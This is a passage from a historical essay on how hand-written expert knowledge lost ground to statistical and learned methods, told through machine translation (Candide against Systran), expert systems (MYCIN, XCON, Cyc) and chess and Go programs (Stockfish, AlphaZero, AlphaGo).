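Jelinek later quoted this as part of a "rejection review". The reviewer wanted to reject the paper by Brown and colleagues, but the conference accepted it, and it is in the first volume of the Budapest proceedings. Way, to whom Peter Brown sent the original review, credits the decision to the programme chair, Eva Hajičová, and her advisers. One of those advisers was Nagao, so people who had built their careers on other methods helped to get the paper accepted.

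Brown also presented the work to translation researchers that year. Pierre Isabelle, who attended, remembered people shaking their heads and grunting in disbelief. He was also certain that Brown had said in public, though not necessarily on that occasion, that statistics was about to eradicate rule-based translation. Brown denies saying it. Both men were recalling events from some twenty years earlier. Isabelle also recalled that few if any of the audience understood the talk well enough to raise a technical objection. They were experts on translation, but their work had never required the knowledge of probability needed to judge this proposal.

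The gap then widened. IBM's main paper of 1993 was written for readers comfortable with college calculus, including constrained optimization. Way argues that by then the statistical side had largely won and no longer needed to persuade anyone else. Brown told Way that the aim had been to get the mathematics right so that linguists could build on it, and that he was sorry they had not.

### Candide against systems that used linguistics

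From 1992, ARPA (called DARPA for much of this period) tested three translation systems it was funding, alongside commercial and institutional systems for comparison. IBM's Candide translated French using statistics. Pangloss, from three American universities, translated Spanish using linguistic rules and stored knowledge. Lingstat, from the company Dragon Systems, translated Japanese using a mixture of methods. The main comparison for French was Systran, a commercial system in the rule-based tradition.

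White and O'Connell (1994) describe the 1993 test in *Evaluation in the ARPA Machine Translation Program*. Each system translated 22 news articles, and eleven native speakers of English judged the results. They rated each sentence for fluency, meaning how well formed the English was. They also rated adequacy, meaning how much of the meaning of an expert translation had survived, and answered comprehension questions using only the machine's version. The maximum for each score is 1.

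| Measure | Candide 1992 | Systran 1992 | Candide 1993 | Systran 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 0.511 | 0.466 | 0.580 | 0.540 |
| Adequacy | 0.575 | 0.686 | 0.670 | 0.743 |
| Comprehension | – | – | 0.729 | 0.813 |

Candide produced better English but conveyed less of the French text's meaning. It was trained mostly on parliamentary debates, which may have put it at a disadvantage in translating newspaper articles.

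In January 1994 ARPA added more production systems and used new texts and a different scale for fluency and adequacy. White, O'Connell and O'Mara (1994), in *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies*, report that XLT, another production system, beat Candide on all three measures, by a small margin for fluency (0.554 to 0.524) and a large one for adequacy (0.786 to 0.638). This time Candide beat Systran on comprehension, so the ranking of those two depended partly on the texts. Pangloss came last among the Spanish systems on every measure, while Spanam, which the Pan American Health Organization had developed for its own use, came first.

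The best translation systems in 1994 were hand-built products that had matured in use, so these results do not show that statistical methods had overtaken linguistic ones by then. But a group with no background in translation had come close to the performance of those products within about five years, whereas the new research system based on knowledge and rules had not.

By 1994, Candide also combined statistics with linguistic knowledge. Berger, Brown and colleagues (1994) explain in *The Candide System for Machine Translation* that the basic models had to learn "speaks" and "speak" as unrelated words. So they added steps that replaced each French verb with its infinitive and a tense marker, and rearranged "my aunt's pen" into the order of the French phrase. Their system translated names and numbers by rule. In IBM's own tests on short Hansard sentences, it got 45 out of 100 right in 1992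 and 62 in 1993. The new system still used some of the old expertise, but IBM no longer needed a person to write the rules that chose one translation over another.

### How fast the field changed

Hall and colleagues found that, in the 12,500 papers they studied, the share of work on probabilistic models began to rise around 1988. Work on classification, which includes labelling words with their parts of speech, rose later. The combined share of all topics that deal with meaning fell steeply from 1978 to 2001 and then levelled off or perhaps recovered.

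They also picked out the ten papers from 1988 that scored highest on the two statistical topics. Six were about speech or came from authors who had published on speech before, including the groups at IBM and AT&T. This suggests that speech researchers brought the methods into computational linguistics. Five of the ten appeared at Coling and only one at the main annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's leading society.

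That meeting changed soon afterwards. *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (Church, 2011) plots two independent surveys of the meeting's papers, one by Jelinek and one by Bob Moore (not the Moore who polled speech researchers). Kenneth Church, who had written one of the ten papers, on labelling parts of speech, recalls that he and his allies had only wanted "a seat at the table". *The Future of Computational Linguistics* (Church and Liberman, 2021) reports that the ACL conferences had very few statistical papers in 1990, and that a decade later nearly all were statistical. By that measure the shift took about twelve years from IBM's Coling paper, close to the thirteen it took in speech recognition.

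Money was one reason the field changed so quickly. Church points out that AI research was in a severe funding slump between 1987 and 1993, which made people receptive to modest methods with reliable results. In the mid-1980s Charles Wayne, a DARPA manager, had restarted funding for language research by promising regular tests on shared data, which let sponsors see whether they were getting anything for their money. Some researchers disliked being tested like schoolchildren, but they were soon running the same tests on their own systems every hour, and groups with no DARPA funding asked to join.

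Such tests favoured statistical methods because a builder could adjust a model, rerun the test and keep whatever raised the score. This was much harder with a large grammar whose rules interacted. The tests also let outsiders prove themselves without first convincing reviewers. Translation tests took place about every eight months, according to Hovy (1994).

DARPA also ran a workshop from 1989 to 1994 that brought speech and language researchers together, and Hall and colleagues found a large spike in speech papers in exactly those years. Statistical work was already rising in 1988, so the workshop can only have sped up a change that had already begun. Shared data helped too. In 1987 Jelinek had urged DARPA to sponsor a large public collection of text, and the discussions that followed led to the Linguistic Data Consortium, which still distributes such collections.

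### The case for the losing side

Chomsky made the most famous objection to n-grams, fixed-length word sequences such as trigrams, in the 1950s. In "the man who said that the ministers had resigned is arriving today", the verb "is" must agree with "man", eight words earlier. A trigram model uses only the two preceding words, "had resigned", to predict the verb. A longer sequence would cover this sentence, but a speaker can always add more words between "man" and "is".

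Chomsky's argument extended to all finite-state methods, which include hidden Markov models. These can handle the example above by keeping separate states for singular and plural subjects, but they cannot handle unlimited centre-embedding, in which a sentence contains another sentence with words on both sides of it. In Church's account of the argument, English allows "If S, then S" and "Either S, or S", where S is any sentence, including another of the same kind. Each "if" needs a "then" and each "either" needs an "or", and the pairs must close in reverse order, like nested brackets. A machine with a fixed number of states can keep track of only so many open brackets, so if English has no limit on nesting, every such machine, however large, will fail on some sentences.

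The usual reply is that people hardly ever nest sentences more than two or three deep, an argument Church made in his master's thesis. He still thinks Chomsky had a point, because a grammar that allows any depth is probably simpler than one that stops at two. That point concerns how best to describe English, but in practice, he reports, attempts to capture rare long-distance links tended to break more sentences than they fixed.

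Yorick Wilks, an AI researcher on the rule-based side, dismissed Chomsky's arguments and judged translation systems by their results. In *Stone Soup and the French Room* (Wilks 1994), he credited IBM with doing better than many sceptics had expected, but argued that purely statistical methods had peaked at about 40% of sentences translated correctly. IBM had then borrowed linguistics piece by piece, he wrote, like the cook in the folk tale who makes soup from a stone and everyone else's vegetables. Systran's French system had reached the level of IBM's Candide in only three or four years, about as long as IBM had taken. Few languages had a collection of translated text like Hansard to learn from. Some translations also required knowledge of the world. In a language that marks gender, the correct translation of "The soldiers fired at the women and I saw several fall" depends on who is likely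 to fall after a shooting.

Wilks was right that Candide had become a hybrid and that parallel text was scarce. He was wrong to believe that nothing longer than a trigram would be practical, because that belief depended on the computers of the time. Whether grammar helped took much longer to settle. Way recounts that adding grammatical constraints made a leading statistical translation system worse in 2003, that several groups reported gains from grammar from 2005, and that a 2008 comparison found no consistent benefit.

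By 2011 Church had come to think that his own side had won too completely. Students no longer heard the old objections, which were still correct, although builders had made progress for twenty years without needing them. One objection came from Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who had proved in 1969 that simple classifiers, which add up a weight for each feature, cannot learn certain patterns. Church had met such a pattern in customer comments recorded by AT&T's operators. An insult such as "Mickey Mouse" was good news for the company if it described a competitor and bad news if it described AT&T, so no single weight for the phrase could be right. Many popular methods of 2011 had the same limitation.

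Church expected that to change. He had helped lead the shift to statistics and knew where its methods fell short. He saw the field swinging between statistics and theory every twenty years or so, and suggested that theory might return in the 2010s, once researchers had used up the easy gains from short word sequences. Ten years later, Church and Liberman acknowledged that the next generation had rebelled, as he predicted, but had turned to neural networks instead of theory.

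## Expert systems and the skill of writing rules

In the 1970s, AI researchers began to write rules for more than grammar. They wrote down what specialists knew about infections, chemical analysis or computer parts, and called the resulting programs expert systems. Companies spent heavily on these systems in the 1980s but lost interest within a few years, even though no method that learned from data had displaced them, as happened to hand-written rules in speech and translation.

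### What a knowledge engineer did

An expert system has two main parts. The knowledge base holds the specialist's if-then rules. The inference engine is a general program that applies the relevant rules to a case and draws conclusions. An engineer can therefore replace the rules about infections with rules about bridges and keep the engine.

A knowledge engineer filled the knowledge base. According to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum coined the term "knowledge engineering", which came into general use around 1975. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter by members of the same Stanford project, describes the work. The engineer first learned enough of the subject to ask sensible questions and helped the specialist organize their knowledge, which was the hardest part. The specialist then proposed rules, and the engineer entered them and reran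 old cases to check that nothing had broken. The specialist tried new cases until the program got one wrong, and the cycle of proposing and testing rules began again.

The cycle of transferring knowledge from specialist to program was slow, and Bennett and Engelmore call this transfer a "crucial bottleneck" in *Experience Using EMYCIN*. The Stanford group had hoped that a specialist could add a rule without reading the others or learning how the engine combined them, but both hopes proved too optimistic. Some specialists needed to see similar rules before they could decide how strong to make a new one, and they sometimes had to understand how the program would use it. A good knowledge engineer therefore needed to know a particular rule base in detail, as well as the method.

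### A rule from MYCIN

MYCIN, the Stanford group's best-known system, advised physicians on antibiotics for serious infections, often before a laboratory had identified the organism. Shortliffe (1976), in *Details of the Consultation System*, describes a version with 200 rules, and by 1978 MYCIN had almost 500. In 1974 an engineer typed in a rule with five conditions. If the organism came from the blood, was gram-negative (a result of a standard stain), was rod-shaped, grew without oxygen and had entered the body through the gut, it was probably *Bacteroides*, with a certainty of 0.9.

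The 0.9 is a certainty factor, a number between −1 (definitely false) and 1 (definitely true). The conditions can be uncertain too. Suppose that the first three are definite, the physician is 0.8 certain that the organism grows without oxygen, and 0.6 certain that it came from the gut. MYCIN took the lowest of these values and multiplied it by the rule's own factor:

0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54

If a second rule supports the same conclusion with a factor of 0.3, it closes 0.3 of the remaining gap to certainty:

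0.54 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.54) = 0.678

A third rule might count against the conclusion, with a factor of −0.4. The program then subtracted and rescaled:

(0.678 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4) = 0.46

MYCIN treated anything with a certainty of 0.2 or below as unknown. If the physician had been 0.2 certain about the gut, the first rule would not have applied.

*Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, another chapter from the project, explains why the last formula includes a division. The original version only subtracted. Eight or nine supporting rules could raise a conclusion to 0.999, but a single opposing rule of 0.8 would cut it to 0.199, just under the threshold, so MYCIN ignored the conclusion. Around 1977 Bill van Melle changed the formula so that the same evidence gave a result above 0.99.

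Certainty factors are not probabilities, and they can mislead when rules overlap. Ten rules with a factor of 0.1 each combine to give 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 0.65, even if all ten reflect much the same fact. IBM's speech group estimated its numbers from recordings and text, whereas most of MYCIN's came from a specialist's judgement. In 1976 the MYCIN group argued by email over Victor Yu's use of factors as fine as 0.05 in the meningitis rules he was writing. Jan Aikins doubted that medicine was that exact, and expected specialists on the East Coast to choose different numbers.

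The numbers mattered less than the argument implied. In 1979 Bill Clancey and Greg Cooper reran ten meningitis cases after rounding every rule's factor to a coarser scale. When they allowed only multiples of 0.2, the recommended treatment stayed the same in all ten cases. With only 0, 0.5 and 1, the list of suspected organisms changed in nine cases but the treatment changed in three. One drug often covers many organisms, so this result may not hold in other fields. For MYCIN, though, most of the skill must have gone into choosing the rules' conditions.

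### The blind test

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared the program with physicians. A doctor unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, a research fellow in infectious diseases, a resident and a medical student each recommended a treatment for every case, using the same written summaries. The treatment the patient had actually received was included as a tenth prescription. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all the prescriptions without knowing who had written each one or that a computer had taken part.

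| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (of 80) | Cases where most judges approved (of 10) | Cases where the treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Stanford specialists (average of five) | 55.5% | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN's lead over the best individual specialist was only two ratings out of 80. The difference among the ten prescribers was statistically significant overall, but one of them was a student whose prescriptions the judges mostly rejected, so that test doesn't show that MYCIN beat the specialists. The ratings are better evidence that MYCIN had reached their level on this narrow task. The physicians who had treated the patients also covered every organism, but in six of the ten cases they gave two or three drugs where one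 or none would have been enough.

MYCIN never went into routine clinical use. According to *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, one reason its builders gave was that most physicians were satisfied with their own choice of antibiotics and had little reason to ask a computer. MYCIN's inference engine had more success than its medical rules. With the medical knowledge removed, it became EMYCIN, a tool for building other systems. In a later commentary, Wyatt credits EMYCIN's release with encouraging widespread experiments by universities and companies in the early 1980s. Bennett and Engelmore describe two quite different systems that used it, including one that helped engineers choose a method of structural analysis.

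### XCON at Digital Equipment

The best-known commercial expert system configured computer orders for Digital Equipment Corporation. Digital let customers choose the parts, so most of the computers it sold were one of a kind. A typical order had about 90 components, and staff had to check that nothing was missing and work out where everything went. Digital had tried and failed several times to automate this work with ordinary programs before John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote the rule-based system, which he called R1 and Digital called XCON.

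In *The Formative Years*, his history of the project, McDermott (1981) is unusually frank about his misjudgements. In April 1979 he had a prototype with 250 rules that could handle simple orders, and he guessed it contained about half the knowledge it needed. Five months later it had 750 rules. He was surprised that special situations took twice as much knowledge as the basic task. He also thought the project would probably have failed if it had started, as it nearly did, with Digital's older and more complicated PDP-11 computers.

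| Date | Rules | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | Prototype |
| September 1979 | 750 | Version that Digital tested |
| June 1980 | 500 | After McDermott's group rewrote it |
| December 1980 | 850 | With repairs and new functions |
| About 1983 | 2,500 | Handling every VAX-11 computer made in the United States |
| 1987 | 6,200 | After further growth |

In the autumn of 1979, six of Digital's experts checked XCON's work on 50 recent orders and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. They were extremely impressed, and people at Digital expected the system to get at least 90% of orders right soon. But from May to December 1980, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. Misunderstandings caused roughly a fifth of these reports, and input errors another fifth. Wrong or missing rules caused about two fifths, which would mean they affected about 16% of all orders if each report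 described one problem. The 50 orders the experts checked had been too small a sample of what customers might ask for.

Digital set up a group of 12 people to look after the system in its first year. Five maintained the program, three collected data on components, three worked on how other departments would use it, and one managed the rest. McDermott reports that the programmers needed about three months to become proficient in the rule language. Polit, a member of Digital's AI staff, writes in *R1 And Beyond* that taking over the system itself took longer, about a year, with much help from Carnegie Mellon. Digital later trained maintainers with a 14-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship.

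XCON's savings are less certain. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a page for students, puts them at $25 million a year and states that the system had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy by 1986. It gives no source for the savings figure and doesn't say whether it accounts for upkeep, which Polit thought was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

### Half the rules changed every year

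By 1987 XCON's performance was still satisfactory, but Digital found it increasingly hard to change. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that about half of XCON's 6,200 rules changed every year, or about 60 a week.

How quickly a maintainer's knowledge went out of date depends on which rules changed. If the changes fell at random, someone who left for two years would find only a quarter of the rules unchanged. If the same rules changed each year, half would be unchanged. Either way, this knowledge expired while the method stayed the same, because Digital kept releasing new components and rules that had been correct no longer covered its products.

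Knowledge of the tools did not last long either. McDermott's group wrote the first version in the language OPS4 and the second in OPS5, and by 1987 Digital was writing a successor in a new language, RIME, to make maintenance easier. The skills that lasted were more general, such as showing experts the program's mistakes to draw out what they know. McDermott had also learned that rules added one at a time become hard to follow, and that rewriting them after most of the knowledge has been added can make them much clearer. His rewrite removed a third of the rules while adding new capabilities.

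XCON's figures are a baseline for the other cases. Much of a builder's detailed knowledge would have gone out of date within a few years even without a paradigm shift, so attributing all of the loss to the shift would exaggerate its effect.

### The slump of 1987 to 1993

Hardware makers were the first part of the industry to fail. Lisp machines were computers designed to run Lisp, the programming language most American AI researchers used. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, praised these machines for letting programmers work out what a program should do while writing it. They thought this style suited small knowledge bases that seldom changed, unlike XCON's. By then, general-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun were beginning to run Lisp well enough at a lower price. Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt in 1987 and its larger rival, Symbolics, in 1993. Engineers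 who knew the Lisp machines' hardware lost the most, since Lisp itself ran on the workstations.

Expert systems were still spreading when the hardware companies got into trouble. In the late 1980s Ed Mahler, who ran the AI programme at DuPont, told Time (*Putting Knowledge to Work*) that the chemical company had 200 knowledge systems in use and expected 2,000 by 1990. He credited the growth to software that ran on ordinary personal computers. But Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal (1987), in *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support*, described theirs as one of very few rule-based expert systems that had ever become operational. They may have been thinking of larger systems than DuPont's. Many small systems could pay for themselves even while large ones rarely went into use.

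The big systems were brittle as well as hard to maintain. They did well on the cases their rules covered but failed badly on others, with no sign that those cases were beyond their rules. Clancey had worried about this in his 1976 messages. In MYCIN, six weak pieces of evidence could add up to a conclusion even when they made no sense together. A physician who saw an odd pairing of drug and disease would ask why the patient had been given that drug, but MYCIN would just combine the numbers.

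Sponsors had also expected too much. Polit recalls that the popular press took up AI around 1982, when Japan made it the focus of a national computing project. He was already warning companies against inflated expectations. DARPA cut AI spending in the late 1980s, during the funding slump that made language researchers receptive to statistics. Japan's project ended in 1992 with few commercial results.

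No learning program had by then beaten XCON at configuring computers or MYCIN at choosing antibiotics. The decline therefore resembles the end of Adobe Flash more than the arrival of hidden Markov models in speech recognition. Rule writers knew how to make such systems work, and their rules still gave good answers. Their skill lost value because companies and sponsors decided that the systems cost too much to maintain, or had hoped for something more ambitious. The change is hard to date because no decisive result marked its start. It also shows that a builder can be right about every technical comparison with rival methods and still misjudge how long anyone will pay for the work.

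### Where the skill went

Digital continued to work on expert systems. Barker and O'Connor (1989), in *Expert systems for configuration at Digital*, describe what the company learned from a decade of building a group of configuration systems. Elsewhere, rule writing continued under other names. Banks and insurers use business rules engines to decide, for instance, which loan applications need a person's attention. These engines descend directly from expert systems. Charles Forgy, the principal designer of OPS, also devised a fast way of matching rules to facts, and the makers of Drools, a popular open-source engine, built it on his method.

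Other people with similar skills build ontologies, which are formal descriptions of the categories in a subject and how they relate. Hospitals use one called SNOMED CT to record diagnoses consistently, and biologists use the Gene Ontology to describe what genes do. Building an ontology requires much the same conversations with specialists as building MYCIN did. Demand for this work never stopped, which is good evidence that the skill kept some of its value, but not that it is now regaining what it lost.

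Cyc was the most ambitious attempt to cure brittleness with more rules. Douglas Lenat began it in 1984 because he believed expert systems failed for lack of common sense, such as the knowledge that a person can't be in two places at once. He employed people to write such facts in formal logic, and expected that the program would eventually know enough to learn mostly by reading. When he died in 2023, after almost forty years of this work, Cyc still depended on people writing facts by hand. Its software found some commercial customers, but the project is strong evidence against the idea that brittleness would disappear once people had entered enough knowledge. In his last year, Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that language models needed a reasoning system like Cyc to be trustworthy.

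In *Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval*, Coppola (2026) accepts Sutton's history but argues that formal representations lost because people had to write every rule and dictionary entry by hand, and that language models can now write them. In Coppola's system, a language model resolves ambiguities, such as whether "with the telescope" describes the man or the act of seeing him. A hand-designed grammar then turns the sentence into logic, and an inference engine draws conclusions in steps that a person can inspect one by one.

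The grammar handled all 33 sentences correctly, and the inference engine passed all 44 tests. But Coppola developed the tests along with the system and fixed failures as they appeared, so the perfect scores are weak evidence of how it would handle new material. XCON's experience after its first 50 orders is a reason for caution. When a language model had to produce the grammatical structure on its own, it linked only 12.4% of words to the right partner. Coppola concludes that the grammar is necessary, but a stronger model could change that result even if the grammar stayed the same.

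Even if Coppola is right, the knowledge engineer's job would not come back in its old form. Coppola described a feature of English to the model, received a draft rule with a test case, and corrected it. MYCIN's builders followed much the same cycle, except that the model now does most of the drafting. A former knowledge engineer could still spot a rule that conflicts with others, or one that works only on the case that prompted it. In the longer term, Coppola plans to have the inference engine check the model's rules too, with no person involved.

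## Chess and Go programs, where the value of hand-written knowledge was measured

Builders of chess and Go programs can measure how much a piece of expert knowledge matters by replacing it and playing the new version against the old one. The programs can play each other thousands of times, and the rules determine who won. MYCIN's evaluators, by contrast, needed eight specialists to judge its advice on ten patients.

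The unit of measurement is the Elo point, from the rating system that chess players use. If one player's rating is *d* points above another's, its expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is:

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A lead of 100 rating points gives an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. The volunteers who develop Stockfish, a free chess program, warn that top programs draw most of their games, which makes the differences between them look small. Winning 19 games out of 100, losing 2 and drawing the rest is a convincing result, but it is a lead of only about 60 points. Ratings earned against different groups of opponents are also hard to compare.

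### Scoring a position and searching ahead

A chess program can rarely calculate to the end of the game, so it needs an evaluation function, which gives any position a score. For decades people wrote these functions by hand, choosing features of the position and giving each a weight. The program then added up the results. If White is a pawn ahead (worth 1.00), has four more moves available than Black (0.05 each) and has an exposed king (−0.60), the score is 1.00 + 4 × 0.05 − 0.60 = 0.60, so White is slightly better.

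The program then looks ahead. If White plays move A, Black has two replies, which lead to positions scoring 0.2 and 0.5. If White plays B, the replies lead to −0.4 and 0.6. Black will pick the reply with the lower score, so A is worth 0.2 and B is worth −0.4. White should play A, even though the highest-scoring position comes after B.

Alpha-beta search reaches the same answer as a full search with less work. Once the program knows that move A is worth 0.2 and that one reply to move B leads to −0.4, it can skip the other reply to B, because B is already worse. This saves the most work when the program looks at good moves first, so builders put much effort into ordering moves. They also wrote rules for abandoning unpromising lines early and following checks further. At a nominal depth of 50, Stockfish 15.1 considered only about 1.5 moves per turn, out of the 20 to 40 usually available.

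### From Deep Blue to AlphaZero

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½ in May 1997. Its 480 special-purpose chips examined up to about 200 million positions a second, and its evaluation function had roughly 8,000 features, most of which people had weighted by hand. The grandmaster Joel Benjamin helped the engineers improve it. Six games are far too few to show how much of Deep Blue's strength came from those features and how much from its speed.

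The strongest chess programs kept this design for another twenty years. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) lists several attempts to learn the evaluation function instead, starting with NeuroChess in 1995, which won 13% of its games against a standard program. By 2015 Giraffe had reached the level of an international master, still well below the best programs. Neural networks were slow, and a faster hand-written function let a program search much further in the same time. A builder who preferred hand-written evaluation in 2015 had two decades of results to support that view.

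Silver and his co-authors worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and their own program, AlphaZero, had no hand-written evaluation. Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability *p* for each possible move and an estimate *v* of the game's result. AlphaZero began with random weights and played against itself. Before each move, a search guided by the network produced better move probabilities, π, and each game ended with a result *z* of 1, 0 or −1. Training adjusted the network to reduce:

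(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p*

The first term is the error in predicting the result. The second falls as the network's move probabilities get closer to those from the search. The full formula also has a term that keeps the weights small. A better network made the next search better, and this cycle continued for 44 million games of chess. People still supplied the rules, an input shaped like the board, and a few settings such as the typical number of legal moves.

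AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, with 5,000 of Google's specialized chips generating the training games. According to *Truth from Zero* (2017), it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none in the match that followed, a lead of about 100 Elo points. It examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

However, Stockfish was handicapped by having only one gigabyte of memory for positions it had already analysed. Under the project's current guidelines, Stockfish needs about four gigabytes on 64 processor threads, the number used in this match, even for a game with one minute per player. This match allowed one minute per move. In a longer match that DeepMind published in 2018, Stockfish had more memory, and AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games and lost 6, a lead of about 50 Elo points.

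Hand-written evaluation was also still improving. Stockfish's developers estimated that Stockfish 11, released in January 2020, was about 150 points stronger than the version that had lost to AlphaZero in 2017. AlphaZero differed from Stockfish in its search and hardware as well as its evaluation, so the matches could not isolate the value of the hand-written evaluation.

### Stockfish replaces its own evaluation

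Stockfish's developers isolated the value of hand-written knowledge in August 2020, when they added a small neural network called NNUE ("efficiently updatable neural network"). The Japanese programmer Yu Nasu had designed it for shogi, or Japanese chess. A chess move changes only a few squares, so the program can update part of the network's calculation instead of repeating all of it. This made the network fast enough for an ordinary processor. Developers trained it on the scores of millions of positions that a program had already searched to a moderate depth. At first that program was Stockfish itself, using the hand-written function that the network would replace.

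The program could now use either evaluation with the same alpha-beta search. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports that the version with the network won 24,193 games, lost 8,543 and drew 27,264, which put it 93 points ahead. A further 40,000 games with more time and more processor threads gave a lead of 89 points. This is much better evidence than the AlphaZero match, because only the evaluation differed and the margin of error was about two points.

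The old function remained useful for a while because it was faster than the network, which helped in lopsided positions where a rough score was good enough. *Stockfish NNUE (Sergio 1817) vs Stockfish 060820 (Sergio 1817) (32 Thread Test)*, a forum thread from that August, records a test in which using the old function in those positions added about 18 points, though 3,168 games are too few for a precise figure.

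In July 2023 Stockfish's developers tested removing the classical evaluation function and found that this weakened the program by about 2 points, according to NextChessMove's *Remove classical evaluation*, a copy of the note that accompanied the change. The function made up roughly a quarter of Stockfish's code, and the developers thought it was probably the best of its kind. They had kept it partly because they hoped it would lead to new inputs for the network or improvements to the search, but it had not. They deleted it, and the first release without it was Stockfish 16.1, in February 2024. By then a program that relied on the old function alone would have been about 250 points weaker, according to the project's wiki, as quoted in the forum post *SF wiki exploration*.

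Stockfish kept its alpha-beta search, combined it with a neural network, and went on winning the main computer championships. Its usual challenger was Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's method. Silver and colleagues, who built AlphaZero, had given some reason to doubt that alpha-beta would survive. They pointed out that such a network sometimes misjudges a position badly. AlphaZero's search averaged over many positions, so these errors tended to cancel out, whereas alpha-beta could carry the largest error through to the choice of move.

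Some chess knowledge has since returned as inputs to the network. Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, added inputs showing which pieces are under threat. Stockfish 19 dropped the redundant ones and added inputs for pairs of pawns. People chose these inputs, but training decides how much each one matters. Stockfish 18 gained up to 46 points and Stockfish 19 up to 44, but the inputs account for only part of those gains because both releases included other improvements.

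### Go before neural networks

Hand-written evaluation never worked nearly as well in Go as in chess. Players take turns placing identical stones on a 19-by-19 board and try to surround territory. Stones don't have fixed values as chess pieces do, and whether a group of stones is safe may depend on a fight elsewhere on the board. A Go player also has about 250 legal moves at each turn, compared with about 35 in chess.

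Early Go programs relied on stored patterns and rules about shape, territory and capture, and they played badly. In 1994 Go Intellect, the program that won the computer world championship, lost all three games against young players despite a 15-stone head start. According to the British Go Journal, strong players could still beat programs in 1998 after giving them 25 to 30 stones. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and machine learning, makes the stronger claim that no scientist found successful heuristics for Go.

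Monte Carlo tree search, which Rémi Coulom, Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári introduced in two papers in 2006, did not need an evaluation function. To judge a move, the program plays many fast, partly random games from that point to the end and counts the wins. It needs only the rules to score a finished game. It also builds a tree of the moves it has tried and plays more of its games from those that are doing well.

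Expert knowledge still helped, but in a smaller role, guiding the search rather than judging positions. Builders used hand-designed patterns to make the random games more sensible and to decide which moves to try first. These programs reached strong amateur level within a few years, so the old patterns still had some value.

### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo added neural networks to this search. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, trained a policy network on 30 million positions from games on an online Go server to predict the move a strong player had made. It was right 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier result. Using only the board and recent moves, without the hand-designed inputs, it still reached 55.7%. A second network, the value network, learned from self-play to predict the winner.

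At each step AlphaGo's search follows the move with the highest value of:

*Q* + *c* × *P* × √*N* / (1 + *n*)

*Q* is the average result of the move so far, *P* is the policy network's probability for it, *n* is the number of times the search has tried it, *N* is the total number of tries for all moves and *c* is a constant, here set to 1. Suppose the search has tried move A 80 times with an average of 0.60, and move B 20 times with an average of 0.50. The policy network gave A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.4. Then A scores 0.60 + 0.6 × 10/81 = 0.67 and B scores 0.50 + 0.4 × 10/21 = 0.69, so the search tries B next. The amount added to B's average shrinks each time the search tries B, so the search will soon return to A unless B's results improve.

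AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. In October 2015 it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0, a win that people had expected to be at least another decade away. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1.

AlphaGo Zero, published in October 2017, learned without any human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, gave it the rules, the shape of the board and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position does not change its value. After three days of training it beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. A larger version trained for 40 days and won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten leading professionals 60–0 online. Their internal tournament gave these ratings:

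| Program | Human games and hand-designed features? | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (January 2017) | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero (October 2017) | No | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | No | 3,055 |

Master used the same kind of network and search as Zero but also drew on human knowledge, and it was rated 327 points lower. That gap is the closest measure here of the value of human knowledge in Go, and by that measure the value was negative. The comparison is imperfect because the two programs may have differed in other ways, such as the length of training. A more controlled experiment gave a similar result. The researchers trained an identical network to imitate human players, and it predicted professional moves better than the self-taught one, but the self-taught player was beating it within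 a day.

Other kinds of expertise had larger effects. In separate tests, a better network design borrowed from image recognition added over 600 points, and combining the policy and value networks added about 600 more. Search added 2,130 points to the finished program, judging by the last two rows of the table.

### How long each kind of knowledge lasted

Sutton cites both chess and Go in *The Bitter Lesson*, but hand-written knowledge lasted much longer in chess. The dates below show roughly when the strongest programs used each kind of knowledge.

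| Knowledge | In use | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written chess evaluation | 1950s to 2020 | About 65 |
| Go patterns and rules as the main way to judge positions | About 1970 to 2006 | About 35 |
| Go patterns to guide random games | 2006 to 2017 | 11 |
| Neural networks that began by imitating Go players | 2015 to 2017 | 2 |
| Alpha-beta search in chess | By the 1970s to the present | About 50 |
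| Monte Carlo tree search | 2006 to the present | 20 |

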